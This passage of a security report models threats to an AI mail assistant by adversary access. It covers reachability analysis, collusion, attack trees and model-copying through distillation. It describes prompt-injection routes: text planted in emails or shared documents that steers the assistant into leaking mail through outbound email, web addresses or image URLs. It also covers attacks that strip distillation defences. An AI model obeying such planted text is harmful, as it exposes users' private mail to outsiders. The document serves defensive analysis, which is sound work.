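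Only the engineer can obtain a company's stored requests without some control failing first. The supplier needs a fault in the sandbox. The outcome is unreachable for the other three adversaries because the model has no tool that opens the logs, not because a filter blocks them. These are the only three unreachable entries in the table, and all three will change if a developer later gives the assistant a tool for searching past requests.

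The assistant stops once a company reaches its spending cap, so anyone who can waste the company's computing can also cut off its staff's access to the assistant. Without a cap, the company would have faced a larger bill but no outage. The vendor may still be right to have a cap, but a softer limit, such as a warning to the administrator at 80%, might be a better compromise.

The labels also affect which adversaries the analyst keeps separate. If each outcome were marked only yes or no, the outside author, the signed-in user and the administrator would have the same seven outcomes, and the rule that merges adversaries with equal outcome sets would put them in one column. But they differ in which controls have to fail first, and a team choosing defences needs to know that. The merging rule should therefore compare labels and controls as well as outcomes.

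One entry in the first row has two labels, which suggests that the row contains two outcomes. An employee who reads their own mailbox through the assistant is using the product as intended, and forwarding a message to their home address doesn't violate their privacy. But if the message contains the employer's plans for a takeover, the employee is the adversary and the employer is the victim. The confirmation step is then useless because the employee will confirm. The analyst should split the row into two outcomes: mail leaving without the employee's consent, and the employer's secrets reaching a competitor.

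The administrator and the engineer also have the same entry in the first row, although one can expose mail from more companies than the other. If that difference would change what the vendor does, the table should have another row for it.

Some entries are technically correct but far-fetched. An outside author could in theory train a rival model on the assistant's answers by getting employees to confirm emails that send those answers out, but this would take an enormous number of confirmations. The entry should stay, since the team can dismiss it when it considers likelihood.

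### Copying a model from an ordinary account

Even an ordinary paying customer can bring about one of the worst outcomes, copying the model. The customer sends the model many requests, keeps the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Microsoft's guide described the hostile version in 2019 as "model stealing" and noted that the attacker uses only legitimate queries.

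In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies count millions of requests and billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The requests went through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. Much of this broke the American companies' terms of use. The agencies don't describe break-ins to steal weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

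Copying a model is awkward to include in a threat model because no single request is the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the companies. The post includes a typical prompt that anybody might send, asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Anthropic could recognise the copying only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The mail assistant's table lists "usage monitoring" for the signed-in user because each request is permitted by design, and the vendor is trying to detect an attack from the requests as a whole.

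Sources disagree about how much the copying contributed to Chinese models' progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

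Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's own training sets, and thought this could meaningfully improve a model. But the best models now also need reinforcement learning at scale, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher whose own company distils from other models, similarly attributes the real leaps in capability to reinforcement learning and describes copied data as mostly a way to get started.

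The two sides contradict each other on at least one point. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that, given the timing, Fable 5 likely had no impact on Kimi K3. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but they are not always careful with dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out.

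Experiments suggest that the benefit is real but varies by task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a small open model on the written reasoning of three commercial ones. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training on bare questions and answers. On MATH, a harder set, it scored between 12% and 16% with the copied reasoning and 11% with bare questions and answers. These results cover one very small model and two maths tests, so they are weak evidence about what a frontier developer would gain. To settle the argument, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the copied answers, and only the companies concerned could do that.

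The vendor of a mail assistant can fill in the outcome table without settling the dispute over how much a copier gains, because the table records only what a copier can reach. The table should list "A rival trains a model on the assistant's answers", which a customer can plainly bring about. "A rival catches up with the vendor" depends on everything else the rival does, so it belongs in a discussion of how bad the outcome would be. Anthropic also warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Any victims would be members of the public, and the analyst should give that outcome its own row if the vendor's model is capable enough for it to matter.

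The entry for the control needs the same care. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training material. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested one such defence, which shifts a model's choice of words in ways meant to harm any model trained on them. Its designers had tested it against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the copy's accuracy significantly above the figure originally reported. An attacker can do this without making extra requests or knowing about the defence.

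Libon and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to have such a defence to state how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the interface accepts and returns. The first two are mostly resources, while the third is part of the access position and is decided by the vendor. Lambert thinks that nobody can fully prevent copying while selling open-ended access to a model through a programming interface, and mentions that a company could instead offer the model only inside its own products. The mail assistant's vendor already does this, which should make its model more tedious to copy. But the supplier and the engineer don't have to go through the interface. The connector carries every email the assistant sends, and the logs hold requests and answers side by side, as training data requires.

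## Adversaries who gain further access or work together

Some outcomes give an adversary new access. If an employee's mail reaches an outsider and one message contains a password reset link, the outsider can sign in as that employee and use the employee's access to do more. The analyst has to follow each adversary until no outcome gives them further access, because an analysis that stops at the first harm will often miss the worst outcomes.

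### Repeating until nothing new appears

The analyst first writes rules of the form "anyone with this access can get that access". The analyst then starts with the access in the adversary's column of the access table, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results, and repeats until a complete pass adds nothing. The process must end because a product has a limited number of parts and ways to reach them.

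To see how far the outside author could get, suppose the mail assistant has no confirmation step or address rule, so it can send mail anywhere and open any web address. Suppose also that employees can reset a forgotten password with an emailed link and need only a password to log in.

| Pass | What the outside author gains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Can send an email to any employee | Entry in the access table |
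| 1 | Can steer the assistant when it reads the email | The model may follow any text it reads |
| 2 | Can search the employee's mailbox, send mail and open web addresses through the assistant | The assistant has these tools |
| 3 | Receives the employee's mail | An email or a web address can carry it out |
| 4 | Can sign in as the employee | Anyone can request a reset, and the link arrives in the mailbox |
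| 5 | Can search the employee's documents and edit shared ones, and can change settings if the employee is an administrator | These come with the account |
| 6 | Can read other company data by connecting it to the assistant | The settings allow it |
| 7 | Nothing new | |

The spending cap protects a company from the outside author only as long as the author can't get into an administrator's account, because administrators can raise the cap.

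The logs and the weights never appear in the list, which agrees with the outcome table. But if the vendor's own engineers use the assistant for their work mail and can reset their production passwords by email, the list extends to the production machines and everything on them. Nobody has written down whether this is the case, and software companies commonly use their own products, so a real team should check.

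If the vendor removes every channel that leads out of the company, the outside author can still steer the assistant, so false summaries, unapproved emails between colleagues and wasted computing remain possible. Everything from pass 3 onwards disappears, including the stolen account, the documents and the settings.

If the vendor removes only the sending tool, the list doesn't change, because the assistant can still put the text of a message into a web address. Removing only the web tool doesn't change it either, so a team that tried one fix at a time would conclude that both were useless.

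The analyst can therefore check the labels in the outcome table by repeating the computation with different controls switched off. The mail assistant has six controls, so this takes one run with all of them working, six with one failing and 15 with two failing.

Even the run with every control working reveals a mistake in the outcome table. A signed-in user can add a paragraph to a shared document that tells the assistant to search the reader's mailbox and email the results to the paragraph's author. When a colleague's assistant fetches the paragraph, it may comply, and it won't ask the colleague to confirm because the mail stays inside the company. The user can then forward the messages to anyone and confirm the sending personally. The table lists "confirmation or address rule" for a colleague's mail, but the entry should be "no control". The user could get an administrator's reset link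 the same way. Extending the confirmation step to internal mail would also close this route.

### Why more access never shrinks the outcome set

*R(A)* is everything an adversary ends up with after starting from access *A*. If *A* is part of *B*, then *R(A)* is part of *R(B)*, because any rule that applies to *A* also applies to *B*. This property is called monotonicity, and the earlier shortcut of copying the signed-in user's outcomes into the administrator's list relies on it. It also means the order in which the analyst applies the rules doesn't affect the result.

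Monotonicity holds if no rule requires the adversary to lack something and no step takes away what the adversary has already gained. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) assumes monotonicity to speed up the analysis of computer networks. Earlier methods followed every possible sequence of changes to the whole network. On an example with five machines and eight ways to attack them, one such method ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The 2002 method needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem, because it records each fact once and never has to consider whether that fact later becomes false.

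Real attacks sometimes use up what they depend on. Ammann and colleagues mention one attack that occupies the only free port on a machine and another that patches the vulnerability it exploited. They thought that treating attacks as monotonic did little harm because a clever attacker could usually get round such obstacles, but they did not model an attacker who gets caught.

Getting caught could limit how much the outside author achieves through the mail assistant. When the outside author resets an employee's password, the employee can no longer sign in and will probably call the IT department within the hour. The IT department then locks the account and perhaps warns everyone about the email that started the attack. The outside author could reach any one of the outcomes after pass 4, but might not have time to reach all of them.

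Having more access rarely hurts an adversary, who can leave it unused. It can hurt if the vendor watches some people more closely because of what they can reach, as it might with engineers. In all these cases the computation makes the outcome set too large, never too small, which is the better mistake when deciding what an adversary could do. The analyst should still note which steps would raise an alarm, because this will matter when the team judges likelihood.

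Putting detection into the rules, with a condition such as "unless the employee has noticed", breaks the method because a fact that was true in one pass could become false in the next. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, lists negation in the rules as a known limit of logic-based attack graphs.

### Attack graphs and what they need as input

An attack graph is a diagram of how an attacker could use one step to make another possible. The best-known tool for producing them by logic is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built for company networks. It takes six kinds of input:

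- reports of known software flaws, and which machines have them
- the software and settings on each machine
- what the firewalls and routers let through
- the people who use the network, and their accounts
- rules for how one kind of access leads to another
- a policy stating who may read or change which data

MulVAL applies the rules to the facts until it has derived every access an attacker could obtain, then lists those the policy doesn't allow. In one example, the attacker breaks into a web server, uses it to reach a file server, and replaces a program there. An employee later runs the program on a workstation, which gives the attacker the project plans stored on it. On a simulated network of 2,000 machines, the reasoning took about 16 seconds.

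Ou and colleagues also ran the tool on a real network with 700 users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one of them let an outsider in. The administrators fixed that one and left the other three, whose fixes would have required restarting the machines. Attackers could use those three only from an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. In this report's terms, they had left the signed-in user out of the analysis, and the three flaws would have mattered if they had included that adversary.

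The tool can also test whether the network would withstand hypothetical flaws, which is much like switching off the mail assistant's controls. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing each flaw alone took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds.

The 2005 version had no rules for flaws that leak information, because the public database it used didn't record what leaked. This is a serious gap for AI products. The outside author's whole route depends on a leaked mailbox containing reset links, so someone has to write the rule for that leak by hand.

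*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) turns the derivations into graphs in which every item points to the rule and facts that produced it. An analyst working by hand can get the same benefit from a "why" column like the one in the outside author's table. If the product later changes, the column shows which outcomes depended on the changed part.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL to machine learning. It defines 11 kinds of access and treats them separately from what the attacker knows. Under its rules, being able to read the model's file gives an attacker read access to the model, which in turn gives knowledge of the model. The attacker also has that knowledge if the model is public. The rules allow an attack that uses manipulated training examples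 to slip inputs past a model only if the attacker has write access to the data and its labels and the owner keeps retraining the model. The analyst has to supply facts that a network scan doesn't produce, such as which data trains which model, where each file sits, and what triggers retraining. Bitton and colleagues warn that all such tools need a lot of upkeep, because someone has to write new rules for new kinds of attack.

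*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to products made of several language-model agents. Its input lists which agents take requests, which produce the final output, which connect to the outside world, what tools and model each one uses, and how data passes between them. One of the test products answers email automatically, much like the running example. The attacker first sends an email that gets the product to reveal its instructions. The attacker then sends a second email asking it to search the mailbox for recent messages marked "Confidential", and the product replies with their senders, subjects and opening words.

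ATAG's graph reproduces this attack, but that is weak evidence that the tool would find a new one, since the rules for the leak follow the steps of the attack the researchers had built. A bigger problem for access analysis is that an agent counts as vulnerable to the first step only if a database lists a weakness in its model and the product lacks an input filter. If the vendor adds any filter, or switches to a model that isn't yet in the database, the path disappears from the graph. The database had 44 records when the paper came out. It seems safer to drop both conditions, assume that the model may obey the attacker's instructions, and treat the filter as a control that could fail.

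Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested how well MulVAL predicts which machines attackers can compromise. They gave it the scan results and network layout for 199 machines in eight made-up organisations, and two teams of security specialists then attacked the machines for two days. The teams broke into 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise.

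Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner, which gave inaccurate information about flaws, and the way MulVAL interpreted that information. They see little reason to doubt the reasoning itself. The result probably doesn't carry over directly to an analysis of one product done by hand, where the facts come from people who know the design. But it is good reason to distrust the label "unreachable", because a single missing fact or rule can make it wrong, such as the fact that the vendor's engineers use their own assistant.

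### Adversaries who pool their access

Collusion means two or more adversaries pool their access. The analyst puts everything they have into one starting list and runs the same computation. By monotonicity, the result contains everything each of them could reach alone. It may also contain outcomes that none of them could reach alone when a rule requires one thing from each.

Two-person review on the production machines is the standard example. One engineer can ask for a session but can't approve it, so the review blocks a lone engineer from all eight outcomes in the engineer's column. Two engineers who work together can approve each other's sessions, which makes all eight outcomes available to them again. An analyst who only adds up what each engineer can do alone will miss this.

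The access table also doesn't show this pair, because it has only one column for engineers. Combining that column with itself adds no access, so the analyst has to enter the engineer twice and write the rule as "can approve anyone's session but their own". The same applies to any control that requires two different people. One attacker who takes over two engineers' accounts can also defeat such a control without an accomplice, but the analyst will find that case with the ordinary computation.

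Five adversaries can form 10 pairs and 31 groups of any size, counting each adversary alone as a group. Adding a second engineer as a sixth adversary raises these counts to 15 and 63. Checking every group would require a separate computation for each one, repeated for each outcome, but monotonicity makes most of these computations unnecessary.

If one adversary can cause an outcome alone, so can every group that includes that adversary. If a group can't cause an outcome, neither can any smaller group within it. For example, an analyst may want to know which of five adversaries, alone or together, could get a company's stored requests to an outsider in the original product, with no second approval. The engineer can do it alone, so all 16 groups that include the engineer can do it too. The analyst then combines the other four adversaries' access, with the sandbox working, and finds that they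 still can't reach the logs, provided that the vendor's engineers don't use the assistant themselves. This rules out the remaining 15 groups, so the analyst needs only two computations to cover all 31.

When the large group can cause the outcome, the analyst checks single adversaries, then pairs, then groups of three and so on, skipping any group that contains a smaller group that can cause it. This produces a list of harmful groups in which every member is necessary. The list is short enough to discuss with the people who run the product, who can use it to see which people or firms they need to keep apart. For example, WhatsApp's private AI processing depends on the relay operator and the host operator not colluding.

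The number of possible groups doubles with each extra adversary, so 20 adversaries can form more than a million. For large problems, it helps to accept groups from which nobody can be dropped, even if they aren't the smallest. Similarly, Ammann and colleagues can quickly find an attack with no unnecessary steps, but finding the attack with the fewest steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

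Software can search in the other direction, starting from the harm. *Discovering, Quantifying, and Displaying Attacks* (Vigo, Nielson and Nielson, 2016) describes a program that computes every set of channels that would let an attacker reach a chosen point in a system. The analyst rates how hard each channel is to obtain, using measures such as the price of a tool or the length of a key, and the program finds the sets that are easiest to obtain. The paper demonstrates this on NemID, Denmark's national login system. It would be harder to estimate how difficult it is for people to work together, but even rough estimates would distinguish two colleagues on the same team from two firms in different countries.

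### Combined capabilities in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets an AI shopping agent pay for things on a user's behalf, using signed authorisations called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2 of the protocol and catalogues 48 threats. It lists 14 access capabilities, such as control of a merchant's signing key or of a tool server, and marks whether each kind of attacker has them by role or must compromise something to get them. It lists four kinds of knowledge separately.

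An attacker who compromises a component gets its permissions, and one who compromises several gets their combined permissions. Colluding attackers likewise combine their capabilities, and they share a goal. Aviv and colleagues don't define "colluders" as a separate kind of attacker, which seems right, because what a group can do depends entirely on its members. The shared goal is unnecessary for an access analysis, because the group's combined access already determines what it could reach.

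One of their demonstrations shows how two harmless-looking capabilities can combine into an attack. A camera shop and its competitor sell through the same payments platform, where all the agents share a set of tools. The competitor runs one of the tool servers and gives its price-quote tool nearly the same name as the official one. Some of the shopping agent's requests therefore go to the wrong server, carrying the identifier of a live transaction. The competitor uses that identifier to call tools reserved for the service that issues payment credentials, and the service answers because the call arrives over a legitimate connection. The attack needs both the identifier, which confers no authority by itself, and the ability to call the reserved tools, which is useless without a live identifier.

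In this case one firm has both capabilities. The computation would be the same if one firm ran the misleading tool and another made the call, but an analyst who considered the two firms separately would miss the result.

The outcome also depends on how a company sets up the protocol. If the shopping agent and the merchant's agent have separate tool servers, taking over one server affects only one side of the sale. If they share a server, whoever controls it can interfere with both sides. A shared component thus lets one attacker do what would otherwise take two, so the analyst should redo the pooled computation whenever a vendor merges two services.

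### Proving which compromises break a property

All these methods can miss a combination because somebody forgot a rule. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, studied when an attacker could cause a false warning in phone apps that alerted people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19. They used automated proof to get a complete list of the combinations that would allow this, at least in a mathematical model of the systems.

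The researchers first used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to try to prove that every warning was justified, but it found an attack. They described that type of attack as a pattern and tried to prove a weaker statement, that every warning was justified unless the attacker had followed the pattern. They added a new pattern each time Tamarin found another attack, until the proof succeeded. The proof showed that any false warning in the model had to come from one of the patterns on the list.

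The study found 27 patterns across three systems, and the systems differ clearly in what an attacker has to compromise. In France's system, ROBERT, one infected user's phone was enough to mark any number of phones as infected. In Germany's Corona-Warn-App, the attacker had to compromise as many phones as they wanted to mark. In the original specification of the third system, DP3T, the attacker also had to compromise those phones before their owners took their tests.

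Morio and colleagues argue that such a list is more useful than the usual statement of what an attacker can do. An operator can more easily judge whether a pattern is really impossible than whether a threat model has left something out. They also didn't have to exclude awkward attackers at the start. A conventional analysis of ROBERT would probably have assumed an honest central server, since no technical measure protects against a dishonest one.

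Tamarin doesn't rely on monotonicity, because a step in its models can remove a fact as well as add one. But this takes time and effort. The proofs for ROBERT needed 14 hours and 43 gigabytes of memory, and people had to write the patterns by hand. The proofs also cover only the model, which assumes unbreakable cryptography and accurate clocks and follows the published specifications more closely than the code that ran on the servers.

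A proof of this kind would currently add little for the mail assistant as a whole, because it would treat the language model as a component that may do anything its tools allow, and the simpler computation already assumes this. Such a proof could be worth the effort for a small part with exact rules, such as the procedure engineers use to approve each other's sessions.

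## Choosing attack techniques to study for each outcome

The outcome table shows which adversaries could bring about each outcome, but not how. For the mail assistant, it has 40 pairs of adversary and outcome. Three are unreachable and one is permitted by design, so the product team has to work out which attack techniques might succeed for the remaining 36. Researchers publish far more techniques than any team can study, so this step mostly involves deciding which ones matter for each pair.

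### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the goal at the root and the ways of achieving it underneath. The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. A leaf is a step that the analyst doesn't break down further.

In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination aloud. The analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any node directly below it is possible, while an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In the example, the only possible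 attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination.

Schneier also noted that an attacker's skill, access, money and tolerance for risk determine which parts of an attack tree matter. Here only access matters. The team can leave the other factors, and any costs or probabilities for the leaves, until it ranks the threats.

Most attacks through a language model need both a way to steer the model and a way to get the result out, so blocking either one stops the attack. A tree needs AND nodes to show this. Shostack (2014), in a book chapter also called *Attack Trees*, recommends using only OR nodes, and shows how easily readers misunderstand an outline that mixes AND and OR nodes. It seems better to keep the AND nodes and write "any of" or "all of" beside each node.

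The analyst can draw eight trees instead of 36, one for each outcome, if every leaf has a separate mark for each adversary. It's probably best for one or two people to draft them. Shostack describes a team that tried and failed to sort threats to elections into trees in a facilitated group session.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to this procedure. Its trees for AI agents have the harm at the root, followed by the objectives an attacker must achieve, techniques from published catalogues, and the concrete routes into the product, such as a support email. In one example, a developer who runs a booking service lets an agent called OpenClaw read support email and query the customer database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions, hoping to get other customers' records. To succeed, the customer must both steer the agent and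 get the records out, which are separate objectives in the tree.

Blocking network access for the agent's commands closes only one route for sending the records out. The agent can still email them, or put them in the address of a picture that the developer's messaging app fetches automatically, so the scenario keeps the highest risk rating. Van hamme and colleagues lower the rating only after adding a list of permitted recipients and a check that removes or rewrites suspicious addresses in the agent's answers. They rate steering as highly likely throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customers' email. All these ratings are expert judgements, not test results. The list of permitted recipients may also protect less than it appears to, because the agent has to be able to answer customers, including the attacker.

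### Dropping techniques by access

A technique belongs in an adversary's part of the tree only if the access it requires is in *R(A)*, the access the adversary has or can gain. If the adversary can gain that access only when some control fails, the analyst keeps the technique and names the control, as in the outcome table. If the adversary cannot gain it even then, the analyst marks the technique as out of reach.

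MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is an obvious source of attack-tree leaves. The July 2026 version groups its techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate purposes, such as gathering information or stealing passwords. Each entry describes the technique and lists the kinds of system it applies to and its maturity level (feasible, demonstrated or realized). The entries have no field for required access, so the analyst has to work that out from the description.

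For example, "RAG Poisoning" means placing hostile content where a product's document search will index it, which requires write access to an indexed source. A signed-in user of the mail assistant has that access because they can edit shared documents, but an outside author doesn't unless an employee saves an attachment to a shared folder. "Unsecured Credentials" means searching a compromised machine for stored passwords and keys. The vendor engineer starts with access to such machines, but the outside author can't reach them unless the vendor's engineers use the assistant for their own mail.

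Some attacks use a model's weights to calculate the most effective hostile text. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of testing at Microsoft, observe that these methods typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give, and that simple handwritten attacks often work as well or better. An outsider can still use the calculated attacks by doing the calculation on a similar public model and then trying the text on the product. The analyst should therefore drop these attacks for everyone except the engineer only if no suitable model is available.

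Microsoft's testers also skip techniques that only work on a more capable model than the one they are testing. A small model may not understand instructions encoded in, say, base64, so testing it with them would waste effort. But the vendor will eventually replace the model, and a more capable one may understand them. Shostack recommends marking dropped leaves of an attack tree instead of deleting them, so that readers can see someone considered them. If the mark includes the reason, the team can also find every leaf it dropped because of the old model's limits.

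### A customer's mail reaches an outsider

The tree for this outcome is small enough to write as a list.

- An employee's mail reaches someone outside the company: any of
  - The assistant gives it away: all of
    - Someone steers the model: any of
      - by planting text that the model reads
      - by changing the system prompt
    - The mail gets out: any of
      - in an email to an outside address
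      - in a web address that the assistant opens
      - in the address of a picture that appears in an answer
  - Someone takes it without using the model: any of
    - from the logs
    - from the mailbox, with the assistant's keys
    - through the mail connector
  - Someone signs in as the employee

The next table applies the filter for the outside author and the vendor engineer.

| Step | Class of technique | Outside author | Vendor engineer |
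|---|---|---|---|
| Plant text that the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Can do it | Can do it |
| Change the system prompt | Configuration change | Out of reach | Can do it |
| Send an email to an outside address | Exfiltration through an agent's tools | If the confirmation fails | Can switch the confirmation off |
| Open a web address containing the mail | Exfiltration through an agent's tools | If the address rule fails | Can switch the rule off |
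| Show a picture whose address contains the mail | Exfiltration through displayed answers | If the answer window loads outside pictures | If the answer window loads outside pictures |
| Copy mail from the logs | None needed | Out of reach | Can do it |
| Open the mailbox with the assistant's keys | Use of unsecured credentials | Out of reach | Can do it, if production machines hold the keys |
| Make the connector copy mail | Tampering with a component | Out of reach | Can do it |
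| Sign in as the employee | Impersonation, to get the password | If the employee is deceived | If the employee is deceived |

The outside author could also reset the employee's password by email, but only after gaining access to the mailbox, so that can't be how the mail first got out. The analyst should cut any branch that works only if the outcome at the root of the tree has already happened.

The picture route depends on a part missing from the vendor's diagram, the window where employees read the assistant's answers. If that window loads pictures from the internet, the model can put mail text into a picture's address, and whoever owns the address receives the text as soon as the answer appears. The employee isn't asked to confirm anything, and the address rule covers only the web tool. In that case, the outcome table's entry for the outside author should change from "confirmation or address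 rule" to "no control" until the vendor blocks outside pictures.

After filtering, the outside author has two routes: deceive an employee into giving up a password, or steer the model and use one of the three exits. Nobody can reliably prevent steering, so the team should study the exits first.

The vendor engineer can also use every attack in the branch where the assistant gives mail away, and can switch off the confirmation step and the address rule. But the engineer would have little reason to attack the model, since copying mail from the logs takes one step and requires no AI technique. A team that started from a catalogue of AI attacks might never study this log copying.

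Requiring a second engineer's approval would turn the engineer's single steps into AND nodes, but it would not hinder the outside author. Blocking outside pictures mainly helps against the outside author, because the engineer has easier routes.

A defence against both adversaries has to limit how much mail can be taken, at a point that neither of them controls. The customer's mail system could give the assistant keys that open only certain folders, or only recent messages. A hijacked assistant, or an engineer who took the keys, could then reach only that mail. The logs would also contain less mail, since they record only what the assistant has fetched. But the assistant could no longer find an email from two years ago, and some customers will want it to.

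### What to record

Once the team has found a route worth studying, it needs to describe it in a way that other people can check. Bullwinkel and colleagues use five headings:

- The system is the complete product or model under test.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate.
- The tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of the attack, the methods used and the exact steps to reproduce it.
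- The weakness is whatever made the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

In one example, a scammer uses indirect prompt injection to make an email assistant show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software.

The actor need not be hostile. In one of the five published case studies, the testers played an average user and asked an image generator for office scenes without stating anyone's gender. They sent each request 50 times and tallied how it depicted people. In another, the actor was a user in distress. The same headings would work for a mail assistant that sends a file to the wrong company by mistake.

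The scheme has no heading for access. Four of the five case studies list access to the model through its interface as the attacker's first technique, as if it were part of the attack. For an analysis by adversary access it is the starting point, so it should have its own row. With that addition, two records for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Heading | Outside author | Vendor engineer |
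|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant and its answer window | The assistant's logs |
| Actor | A stranger with no account | An employee of the vendor |
| Access | Can send mail to the employee | Can read the logs |
| Techniques | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through displayed answers | None beyond opening a file |
| Weakness | The model may obey text in an email, and the window loads outside pictures | One engineer can open the logs alone |
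| Impact | One employee's mail reaches the stranger | Mail from many companies reaches the engineer |

The exact steps can go in a separate file with restricted access, because most readers of the record only need to know that the attack works.

### Rating techniques by rule

Two analysts can disagree about whether a technique is feasible against the same product. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to replace some of the analyst's judgement with executable rules. They define three access positions: a supply chain adversary who can influence the product's components, an attacker who can only send requests to its interface, and an insider with authorised access to its data.

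An assessor scores security controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) using files that anyone can inspect, such as lists of software versions, security policies and the settings of automatic scanners. The full scheme has 62 controls, but the experiments used the 15 that could leave evidence in a public code repository. A control scores 0 if the assessor finds no evidence of it.

The rules then combine these scores using ATLAS, which links techniques to the mitigations that counter them. Some of the controls behind a mitigation are mandatory, and others can substitute for one another. The mitigation's strength is the score of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest substitute, whichever is lower. Each technique has core and optional mitigations. The technique gets the highest feasibility rating, 3, if any core mitigation has a strength of 0. It gets the lowest, 0, only if every core mitigation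 has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

Huang and colleagues used an automatic solver to look for combinations of scores that would make the rules fail, for example by giving no rating or by rating an attack as more feasible after a control improved. All 302 checks passed. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the solver couldn't check whether a technique rated 3 is actually easy to carry out.

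The researchers applied the rules to 54 techniques and five open-source projects. When they recalculated the ratings as if up to eight controls were at full strength, the number of techniques in the lowest band rose in every project, from 2 to 9 in KServe, a system for running models. But every project still had techniques at the highest rating, and KServe had 19, the same number as before. They also made two real improvements to copies of KServe and vLLM, another system for running models, and each changed the rating of only one technique. Improving general security practice does little against a technique when the core defence against it is missing.

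The scores still depend on who assigns them. Two assessors scored 15 controls for each of two projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by one level, and Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to change the ratings much. That may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 only one assessor gave a 0, and a 0 can be enough to raise a technique to the highest rating.

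The choice of rules also matters. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all 54 techniques got the highest rating in all five projects, both before and after the improvements, so the ratings were no help in deciding what to fix.

The framework defines three positions but doesn't report separate ratings for them, which is its main gap for an analysis by access. It also gave every technique the same impact, because a code repository doesn't show how people use the software. A team could use rules like these to mark its leaves consistently, but it would have to add the access filter and the outcomes itself. For the mail assistant, it would also need evidence from outside the code, such as the list of engineers who can open the logs.

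### Defining success by behaviour

Penetration testing traditionally judges whether an attack succeeded by signs such as a stolen password or control of a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes also counting an attack as successful if it makes an AI system violate one of its operational objectives under a stated threat model.

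Their example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts. An outsider with no account plants text in a web page or log entry that the assistant will read. The assistant then marks a serious incident as harmless, and nobody investigates. The assistant has failed at its main job, even though every server is intact. This violates the objective that nobody should downgrade or close a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

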